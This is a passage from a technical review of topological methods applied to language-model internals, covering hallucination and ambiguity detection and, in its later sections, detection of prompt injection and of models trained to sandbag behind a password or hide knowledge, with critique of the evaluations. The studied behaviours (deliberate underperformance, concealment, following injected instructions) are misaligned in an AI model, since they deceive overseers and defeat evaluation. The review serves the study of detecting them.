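The large lead on TruthfulQA is doubtful. Samaga and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label an answer as a hallucination if it added any fact missing from the reference answer, even a true one. The labels split 711, 91 and 15, apparently for hallucinated, correct and uncertain answers. A test set with a fifth of the answers would then contain only about 18 correct ones, so chance could easily shift the AUROC by 0.05 or more.

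The baseline was also unusually weak. With their own labels, Binkowski and colleagues got 0.757 for LapEigvals on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.589 in the HalluZig paper. Samaga and colleagues note the discrepancy with earlier LapEigvals results and attribute it mainly to the unbalanced labels, and partly to different sampling settings. Binkowski and colleagues did not test HalluZig, so no independent result shows how it would perform on the better-balanced data.

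To test whether changes between layers matter, Samaga and colleagues computed an ordinary barcode for each layer separately. The full method's F1 score was 12.78% higher. This suggests that following connections across layers helps, but counting lasting edges would give the same information without any loops.

They also report that the first 70% of the layers gave over 98% of the final F1 score on FAVA, and conclude that hallucinations form fairly early. But a high F1 is easy to get on this test set. The published percentages imply that it has 92 passages, about 56 of them hallucinated. Labelling every passage as hallucinated would give an F1 of about 0.76, while the best HalluZig runs reached 0.80 to 0.82.

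### Models that read and models that write

HalluZig's classifier also transferred between models. It outperformed the attention score by 3% when trained on Vicuna's attention and applied to Llama 3, and by 7% when trained on Llama 3's attention and applied to Vicuna. Samaga and colleagues suggest that different models have similar attention patterns when they hallucinate.

The experiment can't show this, because FAVA's human labels belong to existing passages, and both models processed those same passages instead of generating their own. A classifier that relied on length would also transfer well, since a passage has roughly the same number of tokens for each model.

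This kind of detector may work with attention from a model other than the one that wrote the text. On the RAGTruth summaries by Llama 2 7B, HalluZig scored 0.734 with that model's own attention, 0.729 with Llama 2 13B's and 0.745 with Mistral 7B's. Voronkova and colleagues found that, for each of the four models they compared, some other model's attention worked better than its own. For code by StarCoder2 7B, for example, CodeTD's AUROC was 0.83 with StarCoder2's own attention and 0.92 with that of Magicoder, a model that writes correct code more often.

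An operator could therefore run one open model over text from many others, including models whose attention weights are unavailable. But the open model's attention weights only reflect how it processes the text, so the operator can't use them to determine whether the model that generated the text had stored the right fact and failed to recall it, or had never learned it.

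## Detecting uncertainty and ill-posed questions

A model can be uncertain because it lacks the relevant fact or because the question is ambiguous. A question about an obscure poet's birthplace is clear, but the model may not have learned the answer. "Who won the election in 2016?" doesn't name a country, so the model may be unable to settle it even if it has learned a lot about elections. Asking the user for clarification helps only in the second case.

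Researchers have applied topological methods to detecting both uncertainty and ill-posed questions. The most detailed study, TIPS, uses barcodes to detect ill-posed questions before the model answers. It did better on average than a probe limited to seven numbers, but full linear probes have scored much higher on the same dataset. Question length may explain part of both results.

### Earlier measures of uncertainty

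Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, estimated when BERT, an older transformer, was likely to misclassify text. They had trained it to judge whether sentences were grammatical, or to tell human writing from text by GPT-2. They calculated barcode statistics for each attention graph, counted its edges and cycles, and measured its similarity to common attention patterns. They also used cross-barcodes, which compare the graphs of two heads. A small neural network turned these features into a confidence score s between 0 and 1.

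Nobody can label the correct confidence for a sentence, so Kostenok and colleagues trained their confidence score s by replacing BERT's probability p for the right class with sp + (1 − s) and penalizing low s. If p is 0.1, lowering s to 0.5 raises the result to 0.55, which can be worth the penalty. If p is 0.95, lowering s gains almost nothing. They report that their scores beat standard methods, but the features were only partly topological, and the task was judging grammar, which does not require recalling facts.

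Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, studied generated answers. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud near one of its points. In m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵐ, so in higher dimensions more of them lie near the edge of the neighbourhood. If Q_j is the distance to the j-th nearest of T neighbours, the estimate is

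m = [ (1/(T − 1)) · Σ ln(Q_T / Q_j) ]⁻¹

where the sum runs from j = 1 to T − 1. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of 0.96, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 4.7.

Each point was the activation at the last token of one answer. Yin and colleagues expected wrong answers to have a higher dimension and tested this on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. CoQA and TydiQA supply a passage that contains the answer, while TriviaQA and HotpotQA require the models to recall it. The table gives AUROC for prompts without worked examples. The classifier is a neural network trained on activations from 3,000 labelled examples.

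| Model | Method | CoQA | TydiQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Intrinsic dimension | 0.767 | 0.738 | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.746 |
| Llama 2 7B | Semantic entropy | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.664 | 0.694 |
| Llama 2 7B | Classifier | 0.666 | 0.628 | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.614 |
| Llama 2 13B | Intrinsic dimension | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.775 | 0.749 | 0.764 |
| Llama 2 13B | Semantic entropy | 0.758 | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.708 | 0.736 |
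| Llama 2 13B | Classifier | 0.645 | 0.597 | 0.651 | 0.578 | 0.618 |

These scores include a correction for uneven density. Without it, the averages were 0.737 and 0.751. With five worked examples in the prompt, the lead over semantic entropy shrank to 0.01 or less, and on HotpotQA semantic entropy scored higher for the larger model, 0.781 to 0.769.

The method needs no labels, and it still scored 0.72 to 0.77 when the neighbours came from a different dataset. However, it may just be detecting unusual answers rather than measuring anything local. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours, and performance kept improving as the number approached the size of the dataset. An activation far from all the others is at a similar distance from each of them, as in the example with distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, so it gets a high estimate whatever the shape around it.

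Intrinsic dimension is a geometric measure, not strictly a topological one. The estimate depends on ratios of distances around one point and doesn't detect clusters or loops. For example, a circle and a line segment both have dimension 1, although only the circle has a hole.

### How TIPS describes a question

Jiang and colleagues call a question ill-posed if it has no valid answer or several plausible ones. One of their two datasets is *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). To build it, workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a Google query, then wrote a minimally edited version of the query for each answer. For example, "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" has one answer for Clay Matthews Jr. and another for Clay Matthews III. TIPS has to distinguish the original queries from the edited ones.

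*CLAMBER* (2024) is a benchmark of about 12,000 items that covers many kinds of ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues used 3,200 items in nine classes. One class contains clear questions, and the other eight contain questions with problems such as words with two meanings, missing times or places, unfamiliar subjects, and contradictory examples in the prompt.

TIPS reduces the dimensions of a question's token cloud with PCA, then summarises its H0 and H1 barcodes as seven descriptors. The table gives their values for the unit square.

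| Descriptor | Definition | Unit square |
|---|---|---|
| Mean H0 | Average length of the finite H0 bars | 1 |
| H0 entropy | Persistent entropy divided by its maximum | 1 |
| Top-five share | Share of the total H0 length in the five longest bars | 1 |
| Total H1 | Sum of the H1 bar lengths, divided by the cloud's diameter | 0.29 |
| Longest H1 | Length of the longest H1 bar, divided by the diameter | 0.29 |
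| H1 entropy | As for H0, but 0 if there are fewer than two bars | 0 |
| Loop indicator | 1 if there is any loop, otherwise 0 | 1 |

Logistic regression on these seven numbers then classifies the question, so the last step of TIPS is itself a linear probe.

### The separation theorem

Jiang and colleagues prove that mean H0 and longest H1 can together separate well-posed questions from questions with several answers. They imagine an ideal cloud for each question, with one point per token, whose shape reflects how the possible interpretations relate to one another. The proof assumes that:

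- no distance in the real cloud differs from the ideal one by more than δ, and both clouds have a diameter of at least D;
- for a well-posed question, the ideal cloud is connected at scale a and has no loops at scales above ω times its diameter;
- for a question with several answers, the ideal cloud either splits into c or more groups that are at least s apart, with c at least 2, or has a loop whose bar is at least γ times the diameter.

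If a question has at most T tokens, c groups produce at least c − 1 bars of length s or more, so the ideal mean H0 is at least b = (c − 1)s/(T − 1). Moving from the ideal cloud to the real one changes mean H0 by at most δ and longest H1 by at most 3δ/D. Thresholds halfway between the two kinds of question therefore classify every question correctly if

b − a > 2δ and γ − ω > 6δ/D

These conditions are demanding. With two groups and up to 20 tokens, b is s/19, so even if δ is zero, the gap between the groups must be more than 19 times the scale at which a well-posed question's cloud is connected. The theorem is also no evidence that real clouds meet these conditions. The points are the words of the question, not its possible answers, and it isn't obvious why two meanings of one word would separate the other words into two distant groups.

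The theorem also does not cover questions with no valid answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that an impossible question can have an ideal cloud with the same shape as a possible question's.

### Results on two datasets

The main competing method comes from *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025). It averages the activations of all the tokens in a question and trains a probe on the few most important coordinates, called neurons in the paper. Jiang and colleagues gave this probe seven coordinates to match their seven descriptors.

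The table gives macro-F1 in per cent. F1 combines the share of a class that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and macro-F1 is the average F1 over the classes. The last column gives the best result from prompting the model itself to choose the class.

| Model | AmbigQA: TIPS | AmbigQA: seven coordinates | CLAMBER: TIPS | CLAMBER: seven coordinates | CLAMBER: asking the model |
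|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7 | 73.8 | 40.7 | 34.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.7 | 79.9 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.3 | 75.1 | 41.0 | 37.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 78.9 | 75.5 | 41.9 | 36.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.4 | 68.1 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 44.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9 | 66.5 | 37.4 | 34.1 | 45.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 78.0 | 81.6 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 78.0 | 83.6 | 37.4 | 35.4 | 32.2 |

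On average, TIPS scored 78.60% on AmbigQA and 39.44% on CLAMBER, while the seven coordinates scored 75.51% and 36.64%. But the seven coordinates did better on AmbigQA for three of the eight models. On CLAMBER, simply asking the model worked better than TIPS for both Gemma models and slightly better for Qwen3.6.

Adding the H1 descriptors, which measure loops, made no difference on AmbigQA, where the three H0 descriptors alone scored 78.63%. That score depends entirely on the edge lengths of a spanning tree. On CLAMBER, adding the H1 descriptors raised the average from 36.51% to 39.44%.

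TIPS would also raise many false alarms. On CLAMBER it recognised only 27–33% of the clear questions and assigned each of the others to one of the eight problem classes. It found every prompt with contradictory examples for all eight models, but the theorem doesn't cover contradictions. These prompts are probably easy to recognise by their format, since they contain examples as well as a question.

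### What a full probe achieves

Jiang and colleagues report no comparison with a probe on the whole activation, even in their appendices. Zhang and colleagues had already tested such a probe on AmbigQA. It was trained on 800 examples, compared with 8,288 for TIPS, and was 90.7% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, 93.3% for Mistral 7B and 95.3% for Gemma 7B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both papers, the probe's macro-F1 was about 12 points higher than that of TIPS.

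The two papers also disagree about the smaller probe. Zhang and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 88.6% on Llama 3.1 8B with three coordinates, while Jiang and colleagues report 73.8% with seven. The two groups prepared their data separately and may have chosen different layers or pairs of questions, but it is unclear whether these differences explain the 15-point gap. If the higher figure is right, TIPS did worse than a probe with fewer than half as many inputs.

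### Could it be the length of the question?

The TIPS scores on AmbigQA vary surprisingly little, from 78.0% to 79.3% across models from four families with 8 to 70 billion parameters, while the scores of the seven coordinates range from 66.5% to 83.6%. If the descriptors measured how well each model understands a question, we would expect more variation. A surface property of the questions, which is much the same for every model, would explain the uniformity better.

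Length is the obvious candidate, because people usually clarify a question by adding words. Min and colleagues give examples of six types of ambiguity. In their examples of the four most common types, every clarified version is one to seven words longer than the original. The clarified versions are shorter for the two rarest types, as when "the new family guy season" becomes "family guy season 16".

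Several descriptors depend on question length. If a question has T tokens and all its H0 bars are equally long, the top-five share is 5/(T − 1), which is 0.50 for 11 tokens and 0.33 for 16. A longer question also has more chances to form a loop. A later section covers a proof that H0 features can reveal the exact number of tokens.

Mean H0 may depend on length even more strongly. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few coordinates of the first token have very large values that hardly change with the text. In Llama 2 7B, the largest averages about 2,600, while the median size is 0.2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports a similarly stable outlier token in Qwen3 4B.

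Suppose such a token lies 1,000 away from the rest and every other H0 bar has length 10. Mean H0 is then 109 for 11 tokens and 76 for 16, so it mostly reflects the number of tokens. PCA would not remove the outlier, because it keeps the directions with the most variance. Leaving the outlier out of the cloud or rescaling all activations to the same length would remove the effect.

Jiang and colleagues report no control for question length, so length's contribution is unknown. If the lengths of both kinds of question followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations apart for length alone to match the TIPS score. Training the same classifier on token count alone, then repeating the experiment with pairs of equal length, would be a simple test.

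The full probe may have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that coordinate 2070 was the most informative single coordinate in Mistral 7B. Sun and colleagues list the same number as one of two coordinates with massive values in Mixtral 8x7B, a related model. A fixed value of 3,000 at one token averages to 300 over a ten-token question and 200 over a 15-token question. This "ambiguity neuron" could therefore partly measure question length, although nobody appears to have tested this.

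A classifier could also learn to distinguish the original questions from the clear ones by their writing style, because the originals are hasty searches and the clear ones were edited by paid workers. For example, the edited versions of "How many episode in seven deadly sins season 2?" correct its grammar as well as specifying whether to count a special episode.

The labels are also debatable. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) rechecked 1,679 of the questions and counted a question as ambiguous only if its answers conflict. By this definition, 206 questions changed from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 changed the other way. One example is the question of where the oldest bristlecone pine is, which people can answer with a peak, a state or a country without contradiction. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) also found that some questions in the ambiguous class support only one answer as worded.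 A probe that matches the original labels 95% of the time has probably learned something besides ambiguity in this stricter sense.

### Steering towards clarification

Jiang and colleagues also used the seven descriptors to make models ask for clarification more often. They split the training questions into two groups, those where the model had acknowledged the problem and those where it had just answered. For each new question, they found the questions in each group with the most similar descriptors and averaged their activations. They then subtracted the second group's average from the first's and added a multiple of the difference to every token's activation at one layer. The method uses topology only to select the examples, since the change to the activations is an ordinary difference in means.

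In one example, a user asked when India conducted the nuclear test at Pokhran. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 18 May 1974. After steering, it replied that India has conducted several tests and asked which one the user meant.

The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 judged acceptable, meaning that they contained a request for clarification, a disclaimer or a refusal to answer. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs. The rival method changes only seven coordinates.

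| Model | Dataset | TIPS | Seven coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AmbigQA | 76.2 ± 10.4 | 41.5 ± 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLAMBER | 57.0 ± 7.9 | 41.7 ± 12.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | AmbigQA | 35.0 ± 20.8 | 3.0 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | CLAMBER | 36.4 ± 10.6 | 23.5 ± 2.7 |

The average is 51.2% for TIPS and 27.4% for the rival method, but this comparison is even less fair than the one for detection, because TIPS changes every coordinate. Zhang and colleagues had already found that changing every coordinate works better than changing only a few, even without topology. On AmbigQA, changing every coordinate made Llama 3.1 8B abstain on 62.8% of the questions it had previously answered, compared with 52.0% for changing three. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 68.8% for every coordinate and 18.0% for a single one. To show that topology helps, researchers would need to compare TIPS with a difference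 in means that also changes every coordinate, computed from either all the examples or the same number of randomly chosen examples as TIPS uses.

The test used only questions that the models had answered without acknowledging a problem, so it can't show whether steering also makes them report problems with clear questions. This is a risk because adding a large multiple of a linear direction for unanswerable questions made models decline nearly all answerable questions too.

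### Attention heads and invented facts

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* studies uncertainty about answers using 200 questions put to four models. Half the questions had known answers, and half had none, for example because they asked about an invented person or a future event. The entropy of the models' next-token predictions separated the two halves with a pooled AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length alone. Entropy failed on citations because the models invented references with more confidence than they recalled real ones.

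An appendix reports barcodes for point clouds in which each point is one attention head. Its hypothesis is that "fragmentation", the total length of the H0 bars, is higher when a model makes something up.

| Type of question | Fragmentation | H1 lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| True but surprising facts | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Plausible inventions | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Obvious inventions | 12.4 | 0.3 |

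The differences look large, but the appendix gives only these averages. It doesn't report an AUROC, a measure of spread or the number of responses, so we can't tell whether barcodes would do better than entropy on individual answers. The paper describes the topological results as "not load-bearing" for its main claims.

Another problem is that the appendix table describes the H1 values as mean lifetimes, but a mean lifetime of 4.7 is impossible when the fragmentation is 2.3. Fragmentation is the total length of the spanning tree, which can't be less than the cloud's diameter, and no loop can last beyond the scale of that diameter. The H1 values may be totals instead, as a formula in the appendix suggests.

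Even if the numbers are right, the invented questions contain unfamiliar names and events, unlike the factual ones. Attention patterns could differ because of those names, whether or not the model makes up an answer.

### Separating the two kinds of doubt

Whether a question seems ambiguous depends partly on what the reader knows. Min and colleagues give the example of asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. A model that has never learned about the premiere has no basis for treating the question as ambiguous, even though it is labeled ambiguous in the AmbigQA dataset. The dataset's annotators noticed many of the ambiguities only after searching Wikipedia.

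Measures of variation in a model's answers can't separate the two kinds of doubt either. If a model gives each of the two dates in half of its answers, semantic entropy is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if the model doesn't know a poet's birthplace and guesses each of two wrong cities half the time.

To separate doubt about the question from doubt about the answer, researchers could first check which facts a model reliably recalls when asked clearly. They could then write clear and ambiguous questions about both known and unknown facts, with the same number of tokens in each version. A difference in barcodes between clear and ambiguous questions about known facts would indicate doubt about the question, while a difference between clear questions about known and unknown facts would indicate doubt about the answer.

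## Detecting deception and sandbagging

Fay and colleagues conducted the main topological study of deception. In most of their experiments, language models read text that contained hidden malicious instructions, so the models were under attack, not lying. In the others, they trained two models to sandbag by answering questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. Barcodes separated normal from adversarial conditions perfectly in both kinds of experiment, but each barcode described a large set of inputs. Linear methods were almost as accurate at the harder task of labeling a single input.

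It is also doubtful whether a model that answers wrongly unless it is given a password is lying. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of persistent homology on a dataset of lies about facts the model knows.

### Forty-one numbers per cloud

The injection data come from TaskTracker, a collection of just over 62,000 inputs. Each combines a user's request with a retrieved text. In a poisoned input, the retrieved text also contains an unrelated instruction from a safety benchmark. Fay and colleagues used six models: Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3-medium (14 billion), Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B.

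At each of five layers, the researchers drew 64 clouds of 4,096 last-token activations from each class, clean and poisoned. Computing the barcodes of one cloud took about 37 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

They then reduced the barcodes of each cloud to a "barcode summary" of 41 numbers. Of these, 35 come from calculating seven statistics (the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles) for each of five quantities:

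- the deaths of the H0 bars
- the births of the H1 bars
- the deaths of the H1 bars
- the lengths of the H1 bars
- the ratios of birth to death of the H1 bars

The other six are the total persistence, the number of bars and the persistent entropy, each calculated once for H0 and once for H1.

Many of these features are correlated, so Fay and colleagues dropped any feature whose correlation with one they had already kept was above 0.5. For Mistral 7B, this left between four and nine features, depending on the layer. Mean H0 death had the most influence on the results, but it represents a large group of correlated features that includes H1 statistics, so, as they point out, its high ranking does not show that clusters matter more than loops.

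### Topological compression

A logistic regression on the remaining features labelled every test cloud correctly, for all six models and five layers. Compared with clean clouds, poisoned clouds generally had a higher mean H0 death and fewer loops, and their loops formed later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression" because the poisoned clouds have a simpler structure, although their points are further apart.

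Mean H0 death was higher for poisoned clouds in every model, but the other parts of the pattern had exceptions. In Llama 3 70B, the number of loops rose at some layers and fell at others. In the last layer of Phi-3-mini, poisoned clouds had about 136 more loops than clean ones. In the last layer of Mixtral, poisoned clouds had shorter loops than clean ones.

Fay and colleagues also compared attacks from a public contest with 100 clean examples they had generated. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, the number of loops fell from 12 for the clean inputs to 4 for the attacks. Median H0 death rose from 56.1 to 58.9, but the mean fell from 55.4 to 51.7, against the usual pattern. They attribute the lower mean to a few components that merged very early.

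The loop counts may not be comparable. The clean barcode had 64 H0 bars and the attack barcode had 50, so the attack cloud had fewer distinct points, and smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops.

### Is it only a difference in spread?

The later merging and longer loops could both arise simply because the poisoned activations are more spread out. Enlarging a point cloud lengthens all its bars in proportion. The poisoned activations might well be more spread out, because instructions from several benchmarks make the inputs more varied.

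Fay and colleagues don't report a comparison with total variance, but they did measure the average cosine distance between activations after subtracting a baseline activation from each. This distance was usually higher for poisoned inputs in the deeper layers, although in Llama 3 70B it was lower in the middle layers. A simple average of pairwise distances therefore shows much the same difference in spread without using topology.

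However, variance and mean H0 death can rank two sets of points differently. The points 0, 1, 10 and 11 have a variance of 25.25 and a mean H0 death of 3.67, while the points 0, 4, 8 and 12 have a smaller variance of 20 and a larger mean H0 death of 4. Mean H0 death mostly depends on the gaps between near neighbours, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour would be a closer substitute than variance.

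The number of loops might be smaller because the clouds vary in fewer directions. Points on a line have no loops, while the random high-dimensional cloud that Malhotra and colleagues generated had about 238 loops from only 160 points. Counting the directions in which each cloud varies would test this explanation. A change of scale can't explain the smaller number, because enlarging a cloud doesn't change how many loops it has.

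Fay and colleagues' local dispersion ratio comes close to such a count. They apply PCA to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and divide the combined variance along the smaller components by the variance along the largest. Variances of 4, 2 and 2 give a ratio of 1, while 8, 1 and 1 give 0.25.

In the middle layers, this ratio was higher for poisoned inputs than for clean ones when the model followed or ignored the hidden instruction, and generally lower when it refused. Of all the results for these six models, this one relates most directly to their behaviour, but it comes from PCA rather than a barcode. The analysis used 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned inputs, which probably exaggerates the effect.

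### A cloud against a single input

Fay and colleagues compared their classifier with three linear methods trained on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations. Linear discriminant analysis finds weights that push the two class averages apart relative to the variation within each class. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Logistic regression is the usual linear probe. The table gives the accuracy of each.

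| Layer | Barcode summaries | Linear discriminant analysis | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.888 | 0.870 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper concludes that barcode summaries generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers. But the linear methods had to label single inputs, which is a much harder task.

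Pooling many inputs removes most errors. If a probe labels single activations correctly only 55% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 4,096 activations from one class would be wrong less than once in a billion times. Logistic regression is right 87% of the time at layer 1, so a vote over 25 activations would be wrong about three times in a million. A fair comparison would let the linear methods pool their scores over the same clouds, and they would almost certainly reach 1.000 too.

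Smaller clouds also worked for the barcodes. In the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, Fay and colleagues got perfect results with as few as 30 clouds per class and 100 points per cloud. But a system that checks documents as they arrive would need 100 inputs already known to be the same kind, either all clean or all poisoned.

The test sets also differ in size. The linear accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 400 activations, so 0.995 would mean two errors. The barcode classifier was tested on about 39 clouds, 30% of the total of 128. Even if those 39 clouds were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

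Fay and colleagues drew heavily overlapping clouds of activations before splitting the barcode summaries into training and test sets, so the two sets were not independent. If the two classes were equal in size, about 99.8% of the activations in a test cloud would also be in at least one training cloud. Their cross-validation has the same problem.

Because of the overlap, the perfect score may not hold for inputs beyond these 62,000, though the difference between clean and poisoned inputs could still be real.

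Fay and colleagues write that barcode summaries contain information "complementary" to that of linear methods such as probes, and that their main aim is to interpret how the clouds differ. In the conference version of their abstract, they go slightly further and say that the framework complements and extends linear methods. Interpreting the difference is a reasonable aim, since a probe's accuracy doesn't describe the shape of the data. But if the clouds differ mostly in spread, a few simple statistics would describe the difference just as well.

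### One input at a time

A second analysis does produce a barcode for each input. As the first section described, Fay and colleagues plotted each coordinate of an activation as a point in a plane, using its values at two layers. They used 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs in Mistral 7B, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 8B, and measured the total length of the H1 bars.

In Mistral, clean inputs had more total H1 persistence in the early layers, and poisoned inputs had more from about layer 12. In Llama 3 8B, the change came at about layer 15 or later. Fay and colleagues call this change a "phase transition", but it is not universal, since clean inputs in Phi-3-mini had more total H1 persistence throughout.

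As a control, they rescaled each layer's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then shuffled the coordinates so that values from one layer were no longer paired with their counterparts in the next. The difference between clean and poisoned inputs disappeared. Shuffling doesn't change the set of values at either layer, so the difference must depend on how the values pair up.

Shuffling the pairing would also destroy an ordinary correlation. For two rescaled layers with correlation ρ, the variance of the points across the diagonal is 1 − ρ. If ρ falls from 0.95 to 0.90, this variance doubles, and the cloud becomes about 41% wider in that direction. Wider clouds tend to have longer loops. The control therefore rules out an effect of each layer's values alone, but not a simple change in correlation between layers. When the two layers were ten apart, the real and shuffled results largely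 overlapped.

Fay and colleagues also suggest finding informative layers without labels by looking for those where total H1 persistence varies most across all inputs. These tended to be the layers where clean and poisoned inputs differed most, with rank correlations of 0.78 in Mistral, 0.50 in Phi-3-mini and 0.93 in Llama 3 8B. Part of this relationship is automatic, because when two groups of equal size are combined, the total variance includes a quarter of the squared difference between their averages.

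These results are averages over many inputs. Fay and colleagues don't report how accurately the neuron barcodes would classify individual inputs, which a detector would have to do.

### The models with a password

For the sandbagging experiments, Fay and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 3,347 questions modelled on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept only the questions that the original models could answer. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on two copies of each question, one with a password and the right answer, the other with no password and a wrong answer. They call the model "elicited" when the password is present and "locked" when it is absent.

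Logistic regression on barcode summaries again separated the two states perfectly, but the shapes were less consistent. The table shows the adversarial state minus the normal one (poisoned minus clean for injection, locked minus elicited for sandbagging). Each cell gives the change in the average birth of a loop, then in the number of loops.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B, injection | Llama 3 8B, sandbagging | Mistral 7B, injection | Mistral 7B, sandbagging |
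|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00; −87 | +0.01; −3 | 0.00; −4 | +0.01; −27 |
| 8 | +0.06; −80 | +0.34; −28 | +0.03; −119 | +0.19; −14 |
| 16 | +0.32; −18 | +0.05; −135 | +0.24; −155 | −0.04; −11 |
| 24 | +0.99; −80 | +0.12; −62 | +0.57; −154 | −0.67; 0 |
| 32 | +18.3; −192 | +0.98; −28 | +14.7; −166 | −14.6; −9 |

When sandbagging, Llama 3 8B mostly follows the compression pattern, but Mistral follows it only in the early layers. By Mistral's last layer, loops are shorter and form 14.6 units earlier in the locked state, a shift in timing that almost exactly reverses the effect of injection. The claim that one signature holds across both kinds of attack is therefore too strong. A rule learned from Llama 3 8B that loops forming later indicate sandbagging would give the wrong answer for Mistral's later layers.

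The perfect separation could also come from the password itself. Every elicited prompt contains it and no locked prompt does, which could change the activations whether or not the model sandbags. Running the same prompts through the original models, before the password training, would show how much of the difference comes from the added text. A wrong password of similar length would be another useful control.

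The size of the sandbagging clouds is unclear. They can't contain 4,096 different activations per state, as the injection clouds do, because there were only 3,347 questions and Fay and colleagues used only a held-out part of them. A cloud with more points than there were held-out questions would have to repeat some.

The comparison also needs the model's unlocked state, but an evaluator who suspects sandbagging sees only the locked one. With the password, the evaluator could simply ask the questions again and compare the scores. A practical detector would need a different reference, such as the same model before fine-tuning, or clouds from other models known to sandbag. Mistral's reversal suggests that clouds from other models would be unreliable.

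### Is a locked model lying?

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. They warn that a model trained to give false answers may acquire only a "conditioned reflex", in which a certain kind of question triggers a certain output. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that is only a large table of stored responses. Some of its responses would look like strategic deception, but internally the model would produce them the same way as any other response.

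A password-locked model gives the right answer when the password is present, so it hasn't lost the fact. Its wrong answers without the password could be anything from an automatic response to a lie. It might compute the right answer and then output a different one, or it might produce a wrong answer directly. The barcodes can't distinguish these possibilities, and neither requires the model to have a goal that its wrong answers serve.

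Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build clearer cases. They trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something, and kept training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was hiding. One type of model underperformed on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. It reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of new mathematics questions, including some disguised as word puzzles, so the behaviour extended beyond its training examples.

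None of the four lie detectors tested was topological. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer's activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
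| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score is high partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the lie. The two probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so some of their poor accuracy came from badly placed cut-offs.

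Linear probes do much better on some other trained models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes detected a hidden trigger's effect with an AUROC above 0.99. A perfect score on a model with a trigger or password is therefore not unusual, and it doesn't show that the same method would work on models like those of Cooney and colleagues.

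### Rift and the rank of activations

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tests whether lying about a known fact leaves a geometric trace in the activations of a single prompt. The method arranges the activations at one layer in a matrix, with one row per token, and computes its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The "residual rank" is the share left over after the eight largest:

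residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (the sum of all the singular values)

If the method kept only the top two directions, singular values of 6, 3 and 1 would give 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. A higher value means the activations vary in more directions. Nyoma averages the result over all layers. The measure is not topological, because it doesn't detect clusters or holes.

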